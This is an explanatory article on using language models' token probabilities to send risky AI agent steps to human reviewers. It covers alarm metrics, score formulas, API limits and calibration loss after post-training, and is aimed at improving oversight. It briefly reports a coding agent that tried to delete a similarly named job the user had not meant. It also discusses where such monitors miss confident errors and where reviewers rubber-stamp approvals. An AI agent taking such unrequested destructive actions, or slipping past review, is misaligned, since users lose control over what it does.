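# Token-level uncertainty as a trigger for human review of AI agents

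## The escalation trigger and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Some of its actions, such as sending emails, deleting files or moving money, have consequences. As the model writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word), and engineers can use those probabilities to measure how unsure the model was at each step. Such measures are called token-level uncertainty. One proposed use for them is to trigger human review. If the uncertainty of a step passes a threshold, the agent stops and a person reviews the step before it takes effect.

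An escalation trigger is a rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a human. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that escalates if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. Estimating the probability of success is much harder than checking whether a purchase is over budget, and the formula doesn't specify a method. Of the possible methods, using token probabilities takes the least extra computation.

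### Steps and tokens

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of an agent into three parts. The agent reasons about the current state, issues an action such as a tool call or a block of code, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The observation is added to the text the model reads before its next step, so an early mistake can affect every later step. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last.

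A customer-service agent for an online shop is a convenient example because researchers test agents on this job. In *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated shop for testing agents, the agent can cancel pending orders and return delivered ones. It must first identify the customer, and before cancelling an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It transfers the customer to a human only when the request is outside what it can do. The shop rules in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also allow cancellation only while an order is pending.

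Suppose a customer writes that they ordered the same kettle twice and want a refund for one. The agent finds two pending orders on the account, 5182 going to a home address and 5197 going to an office, and has to choose which one to cancel. Asking the customer to confirm the choice is a weak check if they see only an order number. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

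A language model writes one token at a time, and its uncertainty shows in the probabilities it computes before each one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution. The probability of a token is therefore conditional on the tokens before it, and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines it this way for agents.

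Suppose the model writes order numbers digit by digit. It gives the 5 and the 1 probabilities close to one, since both orders begin that way. At the third digit it gives 0.55 to the 8, 0.43 to the 9, and 0.02 to everything else. After the 8, the 2 is almost certain. The choice between the two customers' orders is therefore made at a single token, and the model gives the rest of the tool call high probability.

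The choice of which tokens to score also matters. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the action tokens, which make up the tool call or message the agent commits to, and leave out the reasoning before it. If the agent has already written "I will cancel 5182" in its reasoning, the 8 in the tool call may well get a probability of 0.99 because the model is copying it. Any uncertainty about that digit would have shown up earlier, in the reasoning, which isn't scored.

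The 0.55 is the probability that the model writes an 8 at that point, not the probability that 5182 is the right order. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this distinction central to its design. It uses the spread of the distribution, or the gap between the two most likely tokens, only as raw evidence, which a separately learned function converts into an estimate of success.

### From a score to a person

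The trigger is software that reduces the token probabilities of a step to one number, the uncertainty score, and compares it with a threshold. *ReDAct* (2026) does this with the agent's proposed action, but when the score is too high it hands the step to a stronger model rather than a person. Several trigger designs hand over to a stronger model in this way, and their results transfer only partly to human review, because human reviewers can tire of being interrupted.

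Human review adds steps between the trigger and the outcome. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and lets the agent resume accordingly. In the kettle example, the reviewer would see the conversation, both orders and the proposed cancellation, and could approve the cancellation, change the order number, or tell the agent to ask the customer which address they prefer. The system has to pause after the model has written the call and before the software runs it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person is notified but has no control. A good correction rescues the task, but an unneeded one can derail a run that was going well. Li and colleagues measured this harm for automatic corrections.

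For a short task, it may be best to have a person approve every step instead of building an escalation trigger. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible to approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that someone who reviews every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Anthropic has seen a similar problem in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic describes people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could also turn the requests off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

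A token-level trigger is meant to interrupt people only at the few moments that need review, with almost no added computation. Bouchard and Chauhan note that scores from token probabilities require no extra model calls when the probabilities are available. Running the whole task several times to compare the results multiplies the computation, and asking the model to assess its own work requires another pass over the transcript. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, list probability-based methods as having no inference cost, but they also observe that most frontier models do not consistently provide the probabilities. A company that relies on such a model may be unable to compute a score.

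### Counting alarms

Each step is either good or bad, and the trigger either fires or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical agent might perform 1,000 steps, 50 of them bad.

| | Bad steps | Good steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 30 (justified alarms) | 95 (false alarms) | 125 |
| Trigger stays silent | 20 (missed errors) | 855 (correct silence) | 875 |
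| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of steps that are bad before anyone looks at a score, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of bad steps on which the trigger fires: 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good steps on which it fires: 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 30 of 125, or 24%. (Medicine calls this positive predictive value.)

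A trigger that flags only 10% of good steps can still be wrong in three out of four of its alarms, which a reviewer may find intolerable. Good steps are so much more common than bad ones that even a small share of them outnumbers the justified alarms. Papers that report only a detection rate and a false-alarm rate leave the reader to work out what share of the alarms would be false.

The 20 missed errors are easy to overlook because the trigger never sends them to a reviewer. In the kettle case, a miss would occur if the agent saw only one of the two orders and cancelled it with full confidence, but it was the wrong one. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that relying on an unvalidated score as a safety gate may create false assurance and let confident, incorrect actions through.

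False-alarm rates can be measured per step or per run. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, only about 12% of runs with 20 good steps would finish without an interruption (0.9 to the power of 20). Real false alarms probably cluster in particular runs, so the true share would be higher, but the per-step and per-run rates would still be very different. Li and colleagues count by run, defining the false-trigger rate as the share of successful runs that a method disturbs. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes computer tasks from a weak model to a strong one. Its threshold for acting mid-run is based on the highest score in each run, because a single step above the threshold triggers the handover.

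All of these counts change with the threshold. Lowering it makes the trigger catch more bad steps but also interrupt more good ones. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three bad steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four good steps score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad step scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that successes tend to get higher uncertainty scores than failures. Because AUROC compares failures with successes in pairs, it does not depend on how common failures are, so precision cannot be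 calculated from it alone.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks bad steps above good ones. Calibration is a different property, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines in the usual way: among all predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. If an agent reports 80% confidence in each of 100 cancellations, 80 should be correct.

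The common measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Let an agent make 100 cancellations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and let it assign a confidence of 0.99 to every right one and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 0.97 would stop all 20 errors without a single false alarm. Yet of the cancellations with 95% confidence, none were right. With the two groups in separate bins, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.198. (Put both groups in one bin running from 0.9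 to 1 and it comes to 0.182. Lin and colleagues caution that the choice of bins can change which method looks better.)

Suppose the agent now assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every cancellation. Its calibration error is zero because 80 in 100 are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because no threshold can separate the wrong cancellations from the right ones. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of constant predictor to show that calibration alone does not make a confidence score informative.

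For a trigger, ranking matters more than calibration. Wang and colleagues choose what share of tasks to escalate and set the threshold to match, which they point out uses only the order of the scores. Their scores come from the model's internal activations, but the reasoning holds for any score. A team that can review only 5% of steps needs the worst steps to rank in the top 5%, whatever their exact scores. Calibration matters when the threshold is itself a probability, as in the formula from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, or when someone wants to weigh the chance of an error against its consequences.

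Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix, if past cases with known outcomes are available. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Applying it to a confidence score for whole runs cut calibration error from 0.306 to 0.036. AUROC stayed mediocre, going from 0.684 to 0.682, because a curve that only rises keeps the scores in the same order.

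Good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent takes two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of one half is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives one quarter for the run, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds.

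### The reviewer's share

None of these measures accounts for how well the reviewer performs. In the table above, 30 bad steps reach a person. If that person recognises 20 of them, the trigger and the reviewer together stop 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%, compared with the trigger's detection rate of 60%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that tests of oversight measure the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and whether the task recovers, as well as detection.

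The reviewer's success rate may also fall as alarms accumulate. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alarms among people who receive many, most of them unneeded. PSNet's patient safety primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes busy clinicians who become desensitised and ignore critical warnings along with trivial ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition, and proposes measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting drop in appropriate responses from a known baseline.

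The case for the trigger depends on whether the score points at the right steps and whether the person called to review them catches the error. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty can identify runs that will fail, but that no single score reliably locates the step at which a correction helps. This matters because a reviewer has to be called at a particular step. As for the reviewers, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, with dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users approved them out of sound judgement or habit.

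## Computing an uncertainty score from token probabilities

Researchers have several formulas for turning a step's token probabilities into one score, and the formulas can give opposite answers about the same step.

### Scoring one tool call

In the kettle example, suppose the agent writes `cancel_order(id=5182)` and the model splits this into ten tokens: `cancel`, `_order`, `(`, `id`, `=`, `5`, `1`, `8`, `2` and `)`. The model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 each, with the remaining 0.01 in each case on a single alternative. At the third digit of the order number, the probabilities are as before, with 0.55 for the 8, 0.43 for the 9, and 0.02 spread evenly over the other eight digits.

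The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all *n* tokens:

SP = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For this call it is 0.99⁹ × 0.55, or 0.502, which is the chance that the model writes exactly this call. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so researchers often take the *n*-th root to get a typical probability per token:

LNSP = SP^(1/n)

This length-normalised sequence probability is 0.933 here. Perplexity is its inverse, 1 ÷ LNSP, which comes to 1.071. A perplexity of 1 means that the model had no doubt at any token, and a perplexity of 2 means that it was on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. (Software usually works with the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, and adds them up instead of multiplying.)

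All three of these scores use only the tokens the model wrote. Entropy also takes in the tokens it could have written at the same position:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It is 0.812 at the third digit and 0.056 at each of the other tokens. If the software receives only the *k* most likely tokens, it can sum over only those. Bouchard and Chauhan use the top five and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, which lowers the entropy at the third digit to 0.733. They then divide by ln 5, the maximum entropy for five tokens, and subtract the result from one to get a confidence score, which is 0.544 here.

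The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. It is 0.12 at the third digit and 0.98 everywhere else. The last score is the probability of the least likely token in the call, which is 0.55.

The table compares this call with the same call for a customer who has only one order, where the model gives the third digit a probability of 0.99 as well.

| Score | One order on the account | Two orders on the account |
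|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.904 | 0.502 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.990 | 0.933 |
| Perplexity | 1.010 | 1.071 |
| Average entropy | 0.056 | 0.132 |
| Highest entropy | 0.056 | 0.812 |
| Average margin | 0.980 | 0.894 |
| Smallest margin | 0.980 | 0.120 |
| Least likely token | 0.990 | 0.550 |

Scores that average over tokens barely change when one token is uncertain. The cancellation has a length-normalised probability of 0.933, which suggests confidence, although the model was nearly evenly split over which order to cancel. Suppose the agent's next step is a ten-token message to the customer in which every token has a probability of 0.93 because a synonym would have done as well. Its length-normalised probability is 0.930, so a trigger that uses this score would send the harmless message to a reviewer before the cancellation. The minimum token probability ranks the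 two steps correctly, with 0.55 for the cancellation and 0.93 for the message.

This problem is specific to models that write out their actions. duo-ai's *Logit Algorithms* documents software in which a "novice" agent asks for help when its confidence drops below a threshold. The software also uses the highest probability, the margin and the entropy, but computes them over the agent's possible actions. Such an agent makes one choice per step, so there is nothing to average, whereas a language model makes a choice at every token, and most of those choices are trivial.

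A compromise between the average and the minimum is to average over each short stretch of tokens and keep the lowest result. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* for long mathematical solutions, where a single odd token means little. With a window of four tokens, the worst stretch of the cancellation has a length-normalised probability of 0.855, however long the rest of the text is.

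The paper scores each token by averaging −ln p over the *k* most likely tokens, and it describes larger values as more uncertain. However, the printed formula gives larger values to more confident predictions. With *k* = 2, the doubtful digit scores 0.72 and the other tokens score 2.31, because when the model gives its first choice a very high probability, its second choice gets a tiny one, whose negative logarithm is large. A trigger built on the printed formula would therefore flag the steps where the model was most confident.

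### How length shifts a score

Sequence probability falls as the text gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. A call of 70 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a sequence probability of 0.495. That is lower than the kettle cancellation's 0.502, although the model was nearly certain of every token in the longer call.

Taking the *n*-th root fixes this case, but confident tokens elsewhere in the call can then hide the doubt. Suppose the shop's cancellation tool also requires a written reason, and the agent adds 30 tokens of explanation with a probability of 0.99 each. The doubt about the order number is unchanged, but the sequence probability drops from 0.502 to 0.372, which suggests more doubt, while the length-normalised probability rises from 0.933 to 0.976, which suggests less.

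The minimum stays at 0.55 in this example, but it also tends to fall as outputs get longer. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below 0.5, a ten-token call would contain such a token 18% of the time and a 100-token message 87% of the time. A trigger that uses the minimum will therefore tend to fire on long messages.

Length can determine whether a score seems to work. Bouchard and Chauhan ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. They scored every step and averaged the scores over each run. Sequence probability predicted which runs would succeed with an AUROC of 0.73. The length-normalised form uses the same token probabilities and differs only in taking a root to correct for length, but its AUROC was 0.34, worse than guessing. Failed runs were also longer, averaging 25 turns against 17, and counting the turns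 alone gave an AUROC of 0.81. These figures are rough because there were only 23 failures, but a score that predicts no better than a turn count has not been shown to measure doubt.

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes an early trigger of this kind, in which a question-answering agent turned to a search tool if its first answer was too uncertain, and to a person if the new answer was still too uncertain. For answers of several tokens, the paper rescales the token probabilities so that they add up to one, then compares five formulas for the uncertainty score, including the minimum, the average and the entropy. The average of *n* numbers that add up to one is always 1/*n*, so the "average" score, which is the negative logarithm of that value, is always ln *n* and depends only on the number of tokens in the answer.

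The entropy formula, which they used for most of their experiments on free-form answers, has a related fault. After the rescaling, entropy is highest when all the tokens are equally likely, so the doubtful 8 in the kettle call would lower the uncertainty score from 2.303 to 2.291. The formula was still the best of the five on their training questions, perhaps because the longer answers there were more often wrong.

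### Which tokens to score

The trigger's designer can score the reasoning, the whole action, or only the arguments that matter.

Scoring the reasoning tokens would detect uncertainty that is gone by the time the agent copies its choice into the tool call. But reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and for most of them the model is uncertain only about wording. *ReDAct* found action tokens more informative than reasoning tokens, as a later section discusses. Bouchard and Chauhan leave scoring the reasoning to future work.

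The designer can narrow the score to the arguments within the action that determine what the call does. For the cancellation, these are the four digits of the order number. The product of their probabilities is 0.99³ × 0.55, or 0.534, and their length-normalised probability is 0.855, compared with 0.933 for the whole call. Neither score changes if the agent adds a written reason, and the product is the probability that the model writes this order number given the preceding text. Length also matters much less, because most order numbers in one shop have the same number of digits.

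Scoring only the arguments that matter takes work for each tool. Someone has to decide that the order number counts and the written reason doesn't, and the software has to match tokens to arguments. This is manageable for a shop with a dozen tools, but a coding agent that writes arbitrary commands has no fixed list of arguments, and the part that matters may be a single character in a file path.

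### What a low probability can mean

Even a score computed from the right tokens mixes several kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model splits its probability 0.55 to 0.43 between two options for one token in three different steps. In the first, it is choosing between orders 5182 and 5197. In the second, it is starting a message to the customer with either "Sure" or "Certainly". In the third, it is about to look up both orders and could start with either. The entropy, the margin and the probability of the least likely token are the same in all three steps, but only the first needs human review, because the second affects only wording and either lookup in the third is an acceptable next action.

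Questions with a single right answer have the same problem. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it gives a probability of 0.50 to "Paris", 0.45 to "It's Paris" and 0.05 to "Lyon". The two correct answers have a combined probability of 0.95, but the first-token probability is split almost evenly between "Paris" and "It". Length normalisation can also make a longer answer look more certain than a shorter one that states the same fact. If "It's Paris" takes three tokens, and the last two have a probability of 1 after "It", its length-normalised probability is the cube root of 0.45, or 0.77, while the one-token answer "Paris" gets 0.50.

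### Comparing repeated attempts

Semantic entropy deals with wording by measuring the spread over meanings. The software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c), summed over every meaning c

In the example, the entropy over the three wordings is 0.856. Grouping "Paris" and "It's Paris" together lowers it to 0.199. Grouping rightly leaves the entropy high for the kettle orders, because cancelling 5182 and cancelling 5197 are different actions. Lin and colleagues credit the idea of measuring uncertainty over meanings to Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

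The method helps less when an agent has several acceptable next actions. Looking up 5182 and looking up 5197 also count as different actions, so the score will be high even though either would do. Only a comparison of whole runs can show that both lead to the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan have the agent do each task three more times and use a separate language model to judge whether each new run reached the same outcome as the original. They instruct the model to ignore the order of the tool calls and any extra lookups. They checked its judgments against the shop and airline databases. Of the pairs it labeled equivalent, 88% were, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

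Simpler versions skip the grouping. Han and colleagues sample nine more answers and use the share that differ from the original as the uncertainty score. This needs no token probabilities, but if the software compares the answers letter by letter, it counts "It's Paris" as different from "Paris".

According to Zhang and colleagues, sampling *N* complete solutions uses roughly *N* times the tokens of a single one. With three extra runs, an agent does every task four times. The judge costs little by comparison, at $0.002 per task. Repeating whole runs also requires a simulator or a copy of the system, because an agent can't cancel the same order four times in a live shop.

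An agent can instead sample its next action several times and carry out only one. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this on 50 airline tasks with 647 decision points, sampling five actions at each. This adds about 65 model calls per task, whereas the main advantage of a token-level trigger was that it needed no extra calls.

### Which models give out the probabilities

OpenAI does not return token probabilities for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that setting. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, neither do the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the same restriction presumably applies to them. Developers cannot score the reasoning tokens either, because the guide says they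 never see the raw reasoning, only a summary if they ask for one.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, but tool calls are a separate obstacle. Agents normally use native tool calling, in which the provider returns the tool's name and arguments as a structured object, separate from the model's text. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main API, lists log probabilities as part of a text message but gives no such field for a function call. The developer therefore has no documented way to get the 0.55 that the model computes for the third digit.

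One way around this is to have the agent write its actions as ordinary text, which the developer's own software then turns into tool calls. Bouchard and Chauhan did this for all five of their models, because native tool calls did not give them comparable probabilities. Using text actions doesn't seem to lower performance much, at least for one older model. On 114 shop tasks, GPT-4o mini succeeded at 42 with text actions and 46 with native calls, a difference that chance could explain. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that most deployed agents do not work this way.

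Token probabilities can also be incomplete or missing for text actions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tested four earlier models with reasoning off. All four returned the probability of the token they had written, but three gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives at each position. Margin and entropy can't be computed without those alternatives. According to a later post, one of the three models no longer gave the error. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of probabilities comes back empty when the developer forces the output into a fixed JSON format, a natural way to make text actions easy to parse.

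Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have none of these restrictions. A company that runs one itself can read the full probability distribution at every token, including in the reasoning and tool calls. Companies that host these models for others may return only part of the distribution. For example, Bouchard and Chauhan used top-five probabilities from one such host, Together AI, for their four open models.

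A company whose agent runs on GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot build a token-level trigger. It can ask the model how sure it is, or sample the same step several times. But it has less control over the sampling than Han and colleagues had, because OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which governs how much the samples vary. Some other providers probably have similar limits, since Oh, Park and colleagues found that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities. Outside researchers face the same limits, so they have to test token-level scores on open, smaller or older models, and their results may not carry over to the strongest agents.

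## How post-training changes token probabilities

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Developers then post-train the resulting base model to make it an assistant or agent, using example conversations, people's preferences between responses, and tasks whose answers software can check. Base models tend to have calibrated token probabilities. Post-training often damages that calibration, and nearly all agents run on post-trained models.

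### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some kind of context the next digit is an 8 in 60% of cases and a 9 in the rest, and nothing in the text shows which. A model that gives the 8 a probability of *q* has an average loss of

−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

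The average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.673. At *q* = 0.9 it rises to 0.984, because the loss is very large whenever the 9 turns up. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if predicting the true frequency minimizes its average.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all phrasings of it together, but is right on only 60% of such questions. Lowering the 70% in all these cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on whole answers exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which are those where the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before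 it starts writing. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Each of the more than 650 evaluations sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

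The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. A choice between two customers' orders in a live shop may not resemble it much, so even a base model might be miscalibrated there.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

Researchers noticed early that post-training changes token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were better calibrated, and that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until a simple temperature adjustment fixed most of the problem on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented the effect of human feedback on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found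 no calibration results in any of them.

Newer measurements therefore come from open-weight models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare six models before and after post-training. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
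|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

The calibration error rose by 0.158 on average. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, and only 0.027 came from the chat format in which people normally use the post-trained models.

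Part of the cause may be the way developers use human preferences. They typically train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not those responses are correct. Confident wording differs from high token probability, but the researchers also describe how training towards the preferred response directly takes probability away from the alternatives, some of which may be correct.

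Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version fine-tuned on example conversations and a third version given further preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on example conversations uses cross-entropy loss, as pretraining does, so learning to behave like an assistant apparently doesn't cause the miscalibration.

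### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers now also train models on mathematics, code and other tasks where software can check the result. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO calculates a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

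This reward does not encourage calibrated probabilities. Suppose the shop's agent can't tell which kettle order the customer means, and 5182 is the right one in 60% of such cases. If the agent writes the 8 with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, so the reward favours always guessing the likelier order, whereas cross-entropy loss would be lowest at *q* = 0.6.

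*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that, unless training also rewards entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The paper's proof shows only that such a model is optimal. A model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why variety in the model's responses disappears.

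*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proposes that an update made in one context also affects others. A model represents each context as a vector, or list of numbers. In the two small models Tomihari measured, the vectors for unrelated texts pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction). Because of this overlap, part of each update raises the probability of a rewarded token in other contexts too. The model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them raises their probability further.

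In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy fell sharply early in training, which is known as entropy collapse. Before training, correct responses had a higher average log probability per token than incorrect ones. After training, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. A small reward for entropy reduced the model's overconfidence, and a small penalty on entropy increased it.

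When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on the competition problems of AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. (They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but values this high for long solutions suggest an average per token.) Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which can happen just because more answers are right. But when they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

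The effect on ranking is less clear. AUROC fell modestly on the mathematics tests, from 0.796 to 0.749, but rose on three coding tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

### The token that states the decision

Reasoning creates a separate problem. An agent that has settled on order 5182 while reasoning copies the number into the tool call with near certainty. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned about multiple-choice questions or about whether a prompt was safe, then stated their decision in a single token. Over 64 attempts at each question, between 94.6% and 99.9% of decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, depending on the model and task.

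When the model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different answer, between 92% and 100% of the decisions changed to match the new reasoning, and the new decision tokens still had probabilities close to one. The decision token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion, and is only weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

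GRPO barely improved calibration, since there were almost no moderate probabilities for it to reinforce. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the calibration error was 0.168 before further training and 0.148 after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers reduced it to 0.060. The comparison favors supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first and so had no earlier conclusion to copy.

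A trigger depends more on ranking than on calibration, but ranking gets worse too. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examined models that answer questions about images. It measured ranking by how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the average token entropy of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers scored 0.413 without reasoning and 0.171 when the prompt asked for reasoning. In a version of the model trained to reason, it scored −0.056, slightly worse than random. Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% to 80% across these three conditions. The drop in ranking was much smaller on a set of expert-level questions, where entropy's score fell from 0.479 without reasoning to 0.403 in the reasoning-trained version.

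To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions where the answer appeared in the reasoning, blanked out every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score of the sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. A trigger could blank out the answer in the same way with one more pass over the text, but this would work only where the reasoning repeats the answer word for word.

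Agreement between ten sampled answers held up better. Its ranking score on MathVista rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.767 in the reasoning-trained model, but on photographs of pet breeds it fell from 0.525 to 0.223.

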